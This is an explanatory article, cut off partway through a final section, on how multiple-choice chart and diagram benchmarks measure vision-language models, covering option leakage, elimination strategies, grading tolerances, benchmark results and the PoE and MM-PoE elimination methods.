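# Multiple-choice tests of chart and diagram reasoning in vision-language models, and how eliminating options misleads

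## What a multiple-choice question about a chart tests

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Charts are among the images people most want these models to read, because in medicine, engineering and finance the number someone needs often appears only as a mark on a figure. Researchers measure this skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many chart and diagram benchmarks are multiple choice, so the model receives a figure, a question and a short list of possible answers, and has to pick one.

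A correct answer doesn't show how the model chose it. The model may have read the figure, but it may also have used elimination (ruling out options until one is left), recalled a fact from its training, or picked up a clue in the wording of the options. Elimination is a common exam technique and often a sound one, but it can also rule out the right answer and leave a wrong one, which then appears to have been checked.

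### The June question

For example, a bar chart might show monthly visitors in thousands, with a scale on the vertical axis and no numbers printed on the bars. The June bar reaches 62 and the July bar reaches 85. The question is how many thousand visitors came in June, and the options are 41, 58, 62 and 85.

Test writers call the question the stem, the correct option the key and each wrong option a distractor. NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021), the US National Board of Medical Examiners' manual for medical exam writers, describes the standard format as a stem followed by one correct answer and three to seven distractors. The chance level is the expected score from random guessing, which is 1/k for a question with k options, or 25% for the June question. A free-response question has a stem but no options, so the model answers in its own words or numbers.

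NBME also recommends covering the options to check whether the stem can be answered without them. The June question passes, since anyone who can see the chart can give a number close to 62. "Which statement about this chart is true?" fails because a test-taker can only answer it by judging the options one at a time, which more or less forces elimination. Test-takers can still use the options on a question that passes.

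### From pixels to an answer

Vo's introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In Google's open model Gemma 3, an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 4,096 patches, and averaging neighbouring patches leaves 256 "visual tokens" (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Another layer converts these into the form that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then processes the image tokens and the tokens of the stem and options as a single sequence.

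It writes its response one token at a time. *LRCP* (2026) states the probability of a whole response as

$$p(Y \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, Y_{1:j-1})$$

where $F^v$ is the visual tokens, $F^t$ the text tokens, $y_j$ the j-th token of the response $Y$, and $Y_{1:j-1}$ everything the model has written so far. The options belong to $F^t$, so they can influence every token from the first one on. A model may reply with a letter straight away, or it may first write a reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Each sentence of the trace then joins $Y_{1:j-1}$ and affects what comes after it. If the trace begins with "the June bar reaches 58", that number stays in the input for the rest of the response.

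Patch size can also limit precision. In the Gemma 3 example, each visual token covers a square 56 pixels wide. If the axis of the visitor chart runs from 0 to 100 over 700 pixels, then 58 and 62 are 28 pixels apart, half the width of one token. Commercial models often use a finer grid. Claude uses one visual token per patch of 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, and many OpenAI models use 32-pixel patches. Both companies shrink images that exceed a size limit. OpenAI warns developers about graphs with varying colours or line styles, and Anthropic warns that Claude's localisation of things in an image is approximate.

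### Reading a chart, step by step

A chart encodes data in the position, length, angle or colour of its marks. A diagram shows parts and how they relate. The arrows of a food web link each species to what eats it, the lines of a circuit show what connects to what, and a flowchart gives the order of steps. Researchers don't always separate the two. Yi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count flowcharts and block diagrams as charts in their survey, *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding*. The difference matters for testing because a chart reading can be off by a few per cent, whereas someone who misreads a diagram has usually missed an arrow or followed the wrong one.

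Answering a chart question by reading the chart takes up to four steps. The model finds the right mark, reads its value, does any computation the question needs, and matches the result to an option. For the June question, it finds June on the horizontal axis, follows the top of that bar across to the scale, reads a value near 62 and chooses 62, with no computation needed. Asking how many more visitors came in July would add a second reading and a subtraction. On a diagram, the model follows a link instead of reading a value.

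These steps can fail separately, and *ChartProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tests which ones do. It generates simple questions from the code that drew each chart, so the answers are exact, and sorts the questions by skill. Perception questions need no numbers (which bar is tallest, how many bars there are). Grounding questions tie a label to its bar or ask for the bar's value. Simple-reasoning questions need one operation, such as a sum or a ranking. On bar charts, the open model InternVL-3.5-8B scored 53.5 on simple reasoning, 52.1 on grounding and 36.8 on perception. Training the models only on these simple questions also raised their scores on complex questions in nearly every case. This suggests that much of what looks like poor reasoning about charts is a failure to read them correctly.

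The models in that experiment were small, but larger ones show a similar pattern on harder material. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on charts that professionals use, such as survival curves and contour maps, and found that most failures were in visual perception. Raising the reasoning effort helped 11 of the 12 models, and the median gain across all 12 was 4.5 points. The paper's explanation for the uneven gains is that more reasoning cannot correct a misread chart.

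Models can make large errors when reading a chart. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) describes models that report 40 for a mark level with 50 on the axis, or that find the right region of a map but match its colour to the wrong interval in the legend. Whether an error affects the answer depends on the options. A model that reads June as 63 will still choose 62, which corrects the small error. A reading of 60 falls exactly between the options 58 and 62, and a reading of 58 matches a wrong option.

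### Marking a free-response number

Without options, somebody has to decide how close is close enough. The usual rule on chart benchmarks accepts a numeric answer $\hat{y}$ if it lies within 5% of the true value $y$:

$$\frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{|y|} \le 0.05$$

For June, the 5% tolerance means any answer from 58.9 to 65.1 earns the point. Later papers usually trace the rule to *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022), a free-response benchmark with 9,600 human-written questions and 23,100 generated from chart summaries. *ChartAgent* (2025) calls 5% the standard protocol, and *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still applies it.

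A blanket 5% tolerance is crude. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that it treats the years 1995 and 2008 as a match, so *ChartQAPro* (2025), a successor to ChartQA, requires exact years. The tolerance may also be too wide for ordinary values. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) reports that people who estimate values from charts without printed numbers are consistently within 2%. A 2% tolerance would narrow the accepted range for June to about 60.8 to 63.2.

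The tolerance also grows with the value, while the difficulty of reading a bar depends mostly on the axis. On the visitor chart, a bar of height 62 gets a margin of ±3.1 and a bar of height 4 gets ±0.2, though the two are about equally hard to read. Garre and colleagues drop the percentage and have an expert set a range for each question that needs an estimate. One wind-speed map can be read only as somewhere between 140 and 150 miles per hour, while a child growth chart with fine gridlines can be read to half a centimetre. Expert-set ranges are probably the best of the available rules, but they take expert time on every question.

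### Why benchmark builders like options, and what options add

Multiple choice avoids these problems. The grader compares one letter with the key, which takes almost no effort and gives the same result every time.

Free responses that aren't plain numbers are harder to mark. A second AI model often acts as judge, and judges make mistakes. *HakushoBench* (2026), a set of questions on charts and tables from Japanese government white papers, includes a manual check of 50 Gemini 3 Pro answers that had been marked wrong. The judge was wrong in 9 cases and the reference answer was ambiguous in 13, leaving 28 clear errors. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) had two judge models mark the same free-text answers to questions about videos. The judges put accuracy at 63.2% and 54.0% on one benchmark, and at 22.6% and 30.2% on another, so neither was consistently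 stricter. Letter matching can also fail. Piercy and colleagues found that the scoring programs released with two video benchmarks accept only a bare letter, and mark a correct answer wrong if the model puts it in a sentence.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but the options become part of the input, so the model sees a short list that contains the correct answer. In the June question, the options also reveal the unit (62, where a free response might have said 62,000) and the precision required, since they are all at least 4 apart. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a paper on questions about photographs, lists leakage of information from the options among the problems that a free-response version removes.

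Even the number of answer options affects accuracy. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an experiment on 273 questions about general images, which had been cut down to two options for the main study. When the original longer lists of options were restored, with the same images and stems, accuracy fell by an average of 5.7 points across four models.

### Three routes to 62

One model answers by reading the bar, which is the skill the test is meant to measure. It finds June, follows the top of the bar to the scale, reads a value of about 62, and chooses the option that fits.

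Another model gets only a rough impression of the chart. It can see that June's bar is well short of July's, the tallest, and rises past the middle of the axis, which rules out 85 and 41. It cannot tell 58 from 62, so it guesses and is right half the time. The model has used the chart, but a correct guess is scored as if it had read June's value. How much elimination can raise a score, and when the increase is justified, depends on how reliable each rejection is.

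A third model ignores the chart and picks the option nearest the average of all four. The options 41, 58, 62 and 85 average 61.5, so it picks 62. If the test writer started from 62 and added wrong values on both sides, the average would tend to fall near the correct answer. NBME calls this flaw convergence: writers produce distractors as variations on the correct answer, so the correct answer has the most in common with the other options. Automatically generated questions may well have the same flaw. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the correct answer to the AI that writes the distractors and instructs it to write wrong options closely related to that answer.

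The June figures are made up, so no model can know them in advance. When a chart shows real data, a model can also answer by recall, using facts learned in training. In *See or Recall*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a question about the price of oil in 2015 without the line chart that goes with it. The question came from the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, a 53-question test designed for people. GPT-4 chose the right range, $37.04 to $60.95, and explained that prices had moved between roughly $37 and $61 that year because of oversupply and weak demand.

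That explanation sounds like recall, and Li and colleagues treat it as such, but the options make this less certain. The three distractors were $35 to $65, $48.36 to $60.95 and $37.04 to $48.36. The correct answer shares its lower end with one distractor and its upper end with another, so a test-taker who knew nothing about oil could have found it from that overlap.

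## The benchmarks and how current models score on them

Scores on two benchmarks can mean different things even when both ask about the same kind of chart. The benchmarks may differ in how many options they offer (one may have two and another none) and in whether a person or an AI model wrote the distractors.

### Tests written for people

The oil-price question comes from the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which has 53 multiple-choice questions covering 12 kinds of chart. Its developers built it using the standard procedure for psychological and educational tests. Random guessing would score 25% on its four-option questions. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* reports that people averaged 66% on VLAT in earlier research and that vision-language models averaged 58%.

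VLAT has been public since 2017, and AI developers have very probably included it in their training data. A variant called reVLAT keeps the questions and chart types but redraws every chart from synthetic data. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* gave reVLAT to four models and added an "I'm not sure" option to every question. Each model answered every question five times, with the options reordered each time. Qwen3-VL scored 86.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 74.7%, Gemini 2.5 73.2% and GPT-5 49.1%. Colour-coded segments caused many of the errors. Qwen3-VL made no mistakes on area charts and histograms but scored 52% on stacked bars, where a reader has to match a colour to a category and judge the length of a segment that often starts partway up the bar.

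The order of the options also affected Claude's score. In a pilot on 20 of the questions, it ranged from 67% to 79% depending on the order. That is a difference of two or three answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

VLAT has two well-known successors. *Mini-VLAT* (2023) cuts the test to 12 questions, one per chart type, which people can finish in about five minutes. Its scores correlate strongly with full-test scores, but it is too short for comparing models, since one question moves the score by 8 points. CALVI tests whether people notice misleading charts. Its developers define a "misleader" as a choice in drawing a chart that can lead readers to a conclusion the data don't support, and they tried a first version of the test on 497 people. The options matter more than usual on these questions, because a misled reader who finds no option matching the false impression will notice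 that something is wrong and look again.

### School-science diagrams

The best-known diagram benchmark is AI2D. Kembhavi, Salvato and colleagues built it for *A Diagram Is Worth A Dozen Images* (2016) by searching Google Images for chapter titles from science textbooks for grades 1 to 6 and keeping more than 5,000 diagrams, such as food webs and water cycles. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote more than 15,000 questions with four options each. Random guessing would score 25%, and the best model at launch scored 38.5%. A general image question-answering model scored 32.9% after training on AI2D and 29.1% after training on another set of image questions.

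That best model, DQA-Net, used the options in a way that is easy to follow. It combined the question with each option to make four statements. It also turned the diagram into a list of relations, for example that an arrow links a tree to a mule deer. Then it compared every statement with every relation:

$$\gamma_k = \max_i \; s_k^{\top} m_i, \qquad \hat{y}_k = \frac{\exp(\gamma_k)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(\gamma_{k'})}$$

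Here $s_k$ is the vector for the statement made from option $k$, $m_i$ is the vector for relation $i$, and $\hat{y}_k$ is the probability the model gives to option $k$. The four probabilities always add up to 1, so DQA-Net could not reject all four options, and an option that matched the diagram poorly could still get a high probability if the other three matched even worse.

AI2D also gives models many chances to answer from recall. A diagram of foxes, rabbits and plants, for example, shows relations that probably appeared many times in their training text.

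### Distractors from AI models

Newer benchmarks often use an AI model to write the questions and have people check them. For *WikiMixQA* (Foroutan, Romanou and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-turbo wrote 3,528 four-option questions about pairs of tables and charts from the same Wikipedia article. Three master's students checked 2,001 of these. The final benchmark has 1,000 questions, including 595 that the students judged correct and 405 that needed small edits. The students also checked that the wrong options were plausible, but this does little to prevent the convergence flaw that NBME describes, because variations on the right answer are nearly always plausible.

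Every question needs information from two sources, and nearly half pair two tables and involve no chart. Chance is 25% and people scored 87.5%. GPT-4o had the best score at launch, 71.4%, when given only the two tables or charts each question required. Its score fell to 55.2% when it had to find them in images of the whole article, and to 33.5% with no tables or charts. Other models scored lower on charts than on tables. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 77.4% on questions about two tables and 54.7% on questions about two charts.

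The scores for open models are harder to interpret. Every open model scored near or below chance, including those with more than 70 billion parameters. In the breakdown by topic, the largest Qwen model and the smallest InternVL model have the same scores as each other in all seven topics, which looks like a copying error.

*ChartQAPro* has 1,948 questions about 1,341 charts from 99 sources. Only 214 of the questions are multiple choice, with four options each, and another 244 ask whether a claim about a chart is true or false. Most of the rest are free-response questions that need some reasoning or arithmetic. Some can't be answered from the chart, and the model has to say so. People wrote example questions, several AI models produced more like them, and people then removed or rewrote the weak ones.

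Scores varied widely by format. People scored 94% on the four-option questions and 80% on the standard free-response ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best model at launch, scored 78% and 54% respectively. The paper suggests that a narrower range of answers makes a correct response more likely. But a small set of options doesn't guarantee a good score, since Claude scored 65% on the true/false questions, only 15 points above chance.

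The commercial models also gained more on four-option questions than on standard free-response questions when they wrote a reasoning trace first. Claude went from 51% to 78% on the four-option questions and from 39% to 54% on the free-response ones. GPT-4o gained 15 points on the four-option questions and less than 2 on the free-response ones. The models may have used the trace to compare the options. Or the four-option questions may have required more steps, since their writers aimed for complex reasoning such as trend analysis and extrapolation.

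### Three formats on the same charts

*FinChart-Bench* allows a closer comparison, because it asks true/false, four-option and free-response questions about the same 1,200 charts. The charts come from company presentations given between 2015 and 2024. Shu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *FinChart-Bench*, had GPT-4.1 write the questions, checked every one by hand, and kept 7,016, split almost evenly between the formats. The free-response answers are single numbers. These are the accuracies of five of the 26 models, in per cent:

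| Model | True/false | Four options | Free-response number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 50 | 25 | close to 0 |
| GPT-5 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.9 | 91.7 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2 | 83.2 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.1 | 82.8 | 37.3 |
| Llama 4 | 89.6 | 59.7 | 59.8 |

The question format changes how the models rank. GPT-5 beats GPT-4.1 by nine points on four-option questions but loses by one point on free-response ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, nearly matches GPT-4.1 on four-option questions but trails it by 25 points on free-response ones. Llama 4 does equally well on both formats.

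GPT-5's gap of about 30 points can't be attributed to the options alone, because the free-response questions ask for calculations, while many of the others can be simpler. Shu and colleagues also accept only an exact match, without the 5% tolerance that ChartQA allows. Under their rule, a model that reads the June bar as 61 gets no credit, whereas with the four options it could correct so small an error. Half of the charts have the values printed on them, which makes an exact answer possible. Free-response scores were much lower on plain bar and line charts, where a model has to estimate from the axis. Isolating the effect of the options would require asking the same question in both formats.

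Several models scored far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing on the four-option questions. DeepSeek-VL2 got 6.8%, and ChartGemma, which was trained specifically on charts, got 0.3%. The benchmark asks for the answer in a fixed pattern, and these models often failed to produce it, leaving no answer to grade. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's result casts doubt on the low scores for open models on *WikiMixQA*, where the same model got 22.9%. The *WikiMixQA* questions are harder, but a problem in how the models received the material or returned their answers could also explain part of the difference.

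### Why some builders left the options out

*CharXiv* and *ChartMuseum* are free-response benchmarks, and both criticise questions with very few possible answers. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), who built *CharXiv*, criticised older chart tests that used only yes/no questions, arguing that people mostly ask these models open questions. They also showed that scores on the older tests were fragile. When they took 174 questions from three of those tests and wrote new ones about the same charts, the accuracy of one open model, SPHINX V2, fell from 63.2% to 28.7%, while that of the commercial models changed little.

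*CharXiv* has 2,323 charts from scientific papers. Each chart comes with four descriptive questions, such as what the axis label is, and one reasoning question. Most people quote the reasoning score. The answers are short, and GPT-4o grades them.

Models can still guess some answers correctly when a question has no options. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to guess the answers without seeing the charts, and it got 10.8% of the reasoning questions right. It got 4.3% right when the answer was text printed in the chart and 39.4% when the answer was a general phrase that need not appear there. A question about whether a curve rises or falls has only a few sensible answers, even without printed options.

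For *ChartMuseum*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) told annotators to avoid yes/no questions and comparisons between two things, and to ask only questions with at least four possible answers. This keeps the blind-guessing rate at roughly 25% or below. They also ruled out questions that require estimating values not printed on the chart. Questions about such charts instead ask for comparisons with a single correct answer, so marking needs no tolerance for approximate answers. Thirteen researchers wrote all 1,162 questions without help from AI models.

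In one *ChartMuseum* experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet copied out all the printed text and numbers in each chart without seeing the question, then answered from that copy alone. It scored 74.1% on ChartQA this way, against 87.4% with the image, and 15.2% on *ChartMuseum*, against 61.3% with the image. So a model can do well on ChartQA mainly by reading labels, while *ChartMuseum* depends far more on the shapes and positions of the marks.

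### Which tests are saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. ChartQA was saturated before *ChartQAPro* appeared, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 scoring 90.5%. The true/false part of *FinChart-Bench* is saturated, since six commercial models scored between 96% and 98%, and the four-option part is nearly saturated.

Scores on the free-response tests have changed quickly. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists *CharXiv* reasoning scores of 93.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 91.0% for its Claude Opus 4.7 and 86.7% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives scores on *ChartQAPro* and *ChartMuseum* with and without Python tools. The post labels the first number in each pair as the score with tools, but it also says that tools narrow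 the gap between models, which fits the numbers only if the first is the score without tools. The table below therefore treats the first number as the score without tools, and gives accuracies in per cent.

| Test | People | Best model at launch | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CharXiv*, reasoning questions | 80.5 | 47.1 (GPT-4o) | 93.2 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| *ChartMuseum* | 93.0 | 63.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 85.9 without Python, 93.2 with it (Claude Mythos 5) |
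| *ChartQAPro* | 85.0 | 55.8 (Claude Sonnet 3.5) | 71.6 without Python, 72.9 with it (Claude Mythos 5) |

*CharXiv* reasoning is nearly saturated, and the best model scores well above humans. The human score is probably too low, though, because the questions need no specialist knowledge, and Wang and colleagues suspect that mistakes by the participants or the automatic grader lowered it. On *ChartMuseum*, Claude Mythos 5 needs Python to match the human score, which comes from a majority vote of three annotators on 100 questions. Claude Mythos Preview was 5 points behind Mythos 5 without Python and 1 point behind with it, so the test still separates these models when they work from the image alone.

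Scores on *ChartQAPro* have stalled at a lower level. With Python, Claude Mythos Preview scored 73.6%, Mythos 5 72.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 72.3%, all about 12 points below the human score. The models may share a weakness, but some of the gap probably comes from the questions and the marking. Reviewers' first answers matched the original answers only 66% of the time, and the team then settled the differences by discussion. The benchmark also scores text answers by how closely their spelling matches the reference, so a correct answer in different words can lose points.

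### Scientific images in late 2026

Models still often make errors on harder images. On LAB-Bench FigQA, a multiple-choice test on figures from biology papers, Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.9% without Python and 90.7% with it, according to the LessWrong post. The best score on *VIALS-AA* (2026), published on 6 November, is 64%. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, built this test from a benchmark by Handshake AI. The test has 161 tasks on scientific images, such as reading a DNA digest on a gel or finding the shared ancestor on a tree. Models can run code and use tools to inspect the images.

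The published examples are free-response, and the grader compares each answer with a reference. Each model attempts every task three times and passes it only if all three answers are right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 103 of the 161 tasks (64%), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 101 (63%). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%.

Requiring three correct answers has a large effect on scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi scored 45% and Astra 63%. A single run would have made them look much more alike. The rule also makes lucky guesses rare, since random guessing among four options produces three correct answers in a row only once in 64 attempts on average.

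More inspection didn't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored 60% to Sol's 59%. In one published example, a long inspection still went wrong. The image is a gel, on which the height of a protein spot shows its molecular weight in kilodaltons (kDa). The task is to find spot 22 and give the weight range it falls in, which the reference answer lists as 40–50 kDa. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns, measured the marks on the scale and calculated that the faint spot lies at about 48.7 kDa and the printed label "22" at about 53.

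Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at 20 images, with grids and guide lines drawn over the gel. It answered 50–70 kDa, apparently because it mistook the position of the label and its arrow for that of the spot. In a multiple-choice version with 50–70 kDa among the distractors, Grok would have chosen it. If all the distractors were far from 50 kDa, it could have ruled them out and reached the correct answer, 40–50 kDa, without finding the spot.

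## How elimination works and when it is sound

A model that eliminates 85 on the June question and guesses among the other three options will be right a third of the time instead of a quarter. A model that sometimes eliminates the correct answer, 62, gains less, and one that does so often would score higher by guessing among all four.

### What a rejection is worth

Suppose a question has $k$ options and the model strikes out $m$ of them. Call $s$ the probability that the key survives. If the model then picks at random among the $k-m$ options left, the key has to survive and the guess has to land on it, so

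$$P(\text{correct}) = s \times \frac{1}{k-m} = \frac{s}{k-m}$$

Blind guessing scores $1/k$. Elimination does better only if

$$\frac{s}{k-m} > \frac{1}{k}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s > \frac{k-m}{k}$$

The fraction $(k-m)/k$ is also how often the key survives when a model eliminates $m$ options at random, so elimination helps whenever the rejections are better than random. With four options, a model that eliminates one must keep the key more than 75% of the time. If it keeps the key only 70% of the time and then guesses among the remaining three, it scores about 23%, compared with 25% for guessing among all four.

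When a model eliminates options one at a time, the probability that the key remains is the product of its probabilities of surviving each step. If a question has four options and each step keeps the key with probability 0.9, a random guess among the remaining options is right 0.9/3 = 30% of the time after one rejection and 0.81/2 = 40.5% of the time after two. After three rejections only one option remains, and it is the key with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

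The last rejection adds the most because it decides between two options. It is probably also the hardest, since a model will tend to reject the obviously wrong options first. If the three rejections keep the key with probabilities 0.97, 0.90 and 0.65, the final answer is right only 57% of the time. Longer lists are riskier because they need more rejections. With ten options and a 0.9 chance of keeping the key at each of the nine steps, the final answer is right only 39% of the time.

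### How option spacing rescues a rough reading

When the options are numbers, a model can read the chart roughly and choose the nearest option, which rules out all the others at once rather than one by one.

Suppose a model's readings of the June bar follow a normal distribution around the true value of 62, with a standard deviation of 5. About two thirds of its readings then fall between 57 and 67. With the options 41, 58, 62 and 85, the model chooses 62 whenever its reading $X$ is closer to 62 than to 58 or 85. The boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring options, at 60 and 73.5. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$,

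$$P(60 < X < 73.5) = \Phi\left(\tfrac{73.5-62}{5}\right) - \Phi\left(\tfrac{60-62}{5}\right) = \Phi(2.3) - \Phi(-0.4) \approx 0.989 - 0.345 = 0.64$$

Nearly all the errors go to 58, which the model picks 34% of the time.

If the options are 22, 42, 62 and 82, the boundaries move out to 52 and 72. The same model now scores

$$P(52 < X < 72) = \Phi(2) - \Phi(-2) \approx 0.95$$

Under the 5% rule, a free response earns the point between 58.9 and 65.1, which is 0.62 standard deviations on either side:

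$$P(58.9 < X < 65.1) = \Phi(0.62) - \Phi(-0.62) \approx 0.46$$

So the same eyesight earns 46%, 64% or 95% depending on the format. Repeating the sums for a sharper and a blurrier reader gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Standard deviation of the reading | Options 41, 58, 62, 85 | Options 22, 42, 62, 82 | Free response within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 100 | 88 |
| 5 | 64 | 95 | 46 |
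| 10 | 45 | 68 | 24 |

Options don't always make a question easier. The sharpest reader does better on the free-response question than on the one with 58 among its options, because the 5% rule accepts readings down to 58.9, while the 58 option raises the cut-off to 60. Widening the tolerance to 10% would raise the middle reader's free-response score from 46% to about 79%, and *ChartAgent* reports that measured scores on chart questions also rise with wider tolerances.

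Test writers can choose how far the distractors are from the key. In *Backtrader-Bench*, a text-only test about simulated stock trading, Zhao and Raissi (2026) placed every distractor between 7% and 33% away from the key so that a model couldn't rule options out by their order of magnitude. They conclude that a model has to compute the precise value, which slightly overstates the case. On average, the nearest distractor was 12.8% away, so an estimate within about 6.4% of the key would still be closer to the key than to any distractor. On a chart question, that margin would be looser than the usual tolerance for free responses.

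Distractors on both sides of the key can also reveal it, as the average of the June options did. If each of three distractors is equally likely to fall above or below the key, the key is one of the two middle values three-quarters of the time. A model that picks one of the middle values at random would be right 37.5% of the time without reading the question. *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) warns of this for questions that ask for a year, where a model can learn to choose the median. Its remedy is to shift the centre of the range by a random amount before drawing the distractors, and to keep a minimum gap between options.

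### Elimination as an algorithm

In *PoE* (short for "process of elimination"), Ma and Du (2023) turned the exam technique into a two-step procedure for language models. They tested it on text-only questions, mainly with FLAN-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model that is small by current standards.

In the first step, the model sees the question with all its options, and each option $y_i$ gets a score $s_i$, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. The procedure strikes out every option that scores below the average:

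$$Y_{\text{wrong}} = \{\, y_i : s_i < \text{avg}(s_1, \dots, s_n) \,\}$$

In the second step, a placeholder replaces the text of each eliminated option, and the prompt includes an instruction to ignore the placeholders. The model scores the options again, and the highest-scoring remaining option is the answer.

Ma and Du's worked example uses an invented adjective, "wajey", for things that glow, and asks which sentence best fits wajey grapes. The correct answer is that they are easy to pick at night. The wrong options are that they are the size of walnuts, have hints of Muscat, or are full of worms. Converted from log scores to probabilities, the first step gave about 45% to Muscat, 32% to the correct answer, 5% to walnuts and 1% to worms. The average log score corresponds to about 9%, so walnuts and worms, which fell below it, were eliminated. In the second scoring, the correct answer rose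 to 53% and Muscat fell to 27%.

A direct choice would have picked Muscat, presumably because Muscat is a kind of grape. Striking out the other two options couldn't have changed that by itself, because the top-scored option is never below average and so always stays in the list after the first step. The answer can change only when the model scores the options again in the shorter list.

The second scoring helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Across eight reasoning tasks, elimination beat direct choice on five and came close on the other three. On logical deduction, elimination was 53.6% accurate and direct choice 39.8%. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, elimination was 55.0% accurate and direct choice 57.8%. In a follow-up, elimination gained 7 to 19 points on four logic tasks and lost 2 to 6 on four that relied on common sense. The largest gain, 18.8 points,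 came from a set of 32 questions, so it equals six more correct answers.

A variant that eliminated only the lowest-scored option kept the correct answer 91.9% of the time. Eliminating an option at random would have kept it about 74% of the time on those tasks, which have three to five options, so the eliminations were better than chance. Final accuracy was only 68.7%, because the model also missed about a quarter of the questions on which the correct answer remained.

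Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later tested the method on six open language models in *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, again using only text. It usually scored well below direct choice. On a hard exam with ten options per question, Gemma-3-12B scored 10.3% with elimination and 41.2% by choosing a letter. The comparison may be unfair, because Zhu and colleagues seem to have scored the full text of each option, while Ma and Du's sample prompts score the letter.

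Zhu and colleagues' version scores letters, corrects for a model's habit of favouring some letters over others, and deletes the struck options instead of masking them. It gained an average of 6.3 points over direct choice with the same correction on seven-option arithmetic, 2.6 on the ten-option exam and 0.8 on three-option questions. Deleting options beat masking them by 5 to 7 points in all four comparisons, though Ma and Du had reported a negligible difference. Zhu and colleagues argue that elimination adds no new errors because the top option always survives. Striking options adds none, but the second scoring can still replace a right answer with a wrong one, as must have happened on the tasks where Ma and Du's accuracy fell.

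### MM-PoE, the image version

Ma and Du listed the restriction to text as a limitation, which Chakrabarty and Pal (2024) addressed in *MM-PoE*. They added the image to the input and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, including the below-average cut. They tested the method on school-science questions from AI2D, which is based on diagrams, and ScienceQA, using only questions with an image and exactly four options.

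They compared MM-PoE with five ways of choosing directly. The simplest takes the option whose text the model finds most probable, and another averages that probability over the words so that long options don't lose out. A third adjusts the scores for the model's confidence. A "channel" method reverses the direction and asks how probable the question is given the option. The last shows all the options and scores the letters, as Ma and Du did. The published results cover two versions of GIT, a small image-to-text model from Microsoft, with accuracy in per cent:

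| GIT version and test | Letter choice | Best of the five baselines | MM-PoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 version, ScienceQA | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 |
| VQAv2 version, AI2D | 25.3 | 26.4 | 26.5 |
| TextVQA version, ScienceQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 28.2 |
| TextVQA version, AI2D | 24.2 | 27.6 | 26.8 |

MM-PoE came first in only two of the four comparisons, although Chakrabarty and Pal describe it as consistently matching or beating the best baseline. All the scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. With the 982 questions in AI2D's development set, luck typically moves a score by about 1.4 percentage points. DQA-Net, which was trained on AI2D, had reached 38.5% in 2016.

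The elimination step did no better than chance in a further experiment, which varied the number of solved examples in the prompt. The key survived between 71% and 80% of the time, with an average of 74.7% over the 12 runs. According to PyPI's *MM-PoE* page, which documents the released software, the script for that experiment strikes out only the lowest-scored option. Striking out one of the four options at random would spare the key 75% of the time. With $s = 0.747$, $k = 4$ and $m = 1$, the formula predicts an accuracy of 24.9%, and the measured average was 24.0%.

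One of the paper's examples shows that the rejections had little to do with the image. The question asks which of four US states is farthest north, and GIT correctly chose West Virginia. But it had first eliminated Arizona and Oklahoma while keeping Louisiana, the southernmost of the four.

The journal version, *MM-PoE* (Chakrabarty and Pal, 2025), mentions experiments on a third dataset, with 18 options per question, but gives no results for it. MM-PoE is a natural idea, but it was tested on models too weak to use it, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether elimination helps a current vision-language model.

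### Why elimination can be legitimate

Elimination is a valid form of argument. If exactly one of the listed options is correct and every rejected option is wrong, the one left over must be correct. On a chart question, that means each rejection has to be based on the figure.

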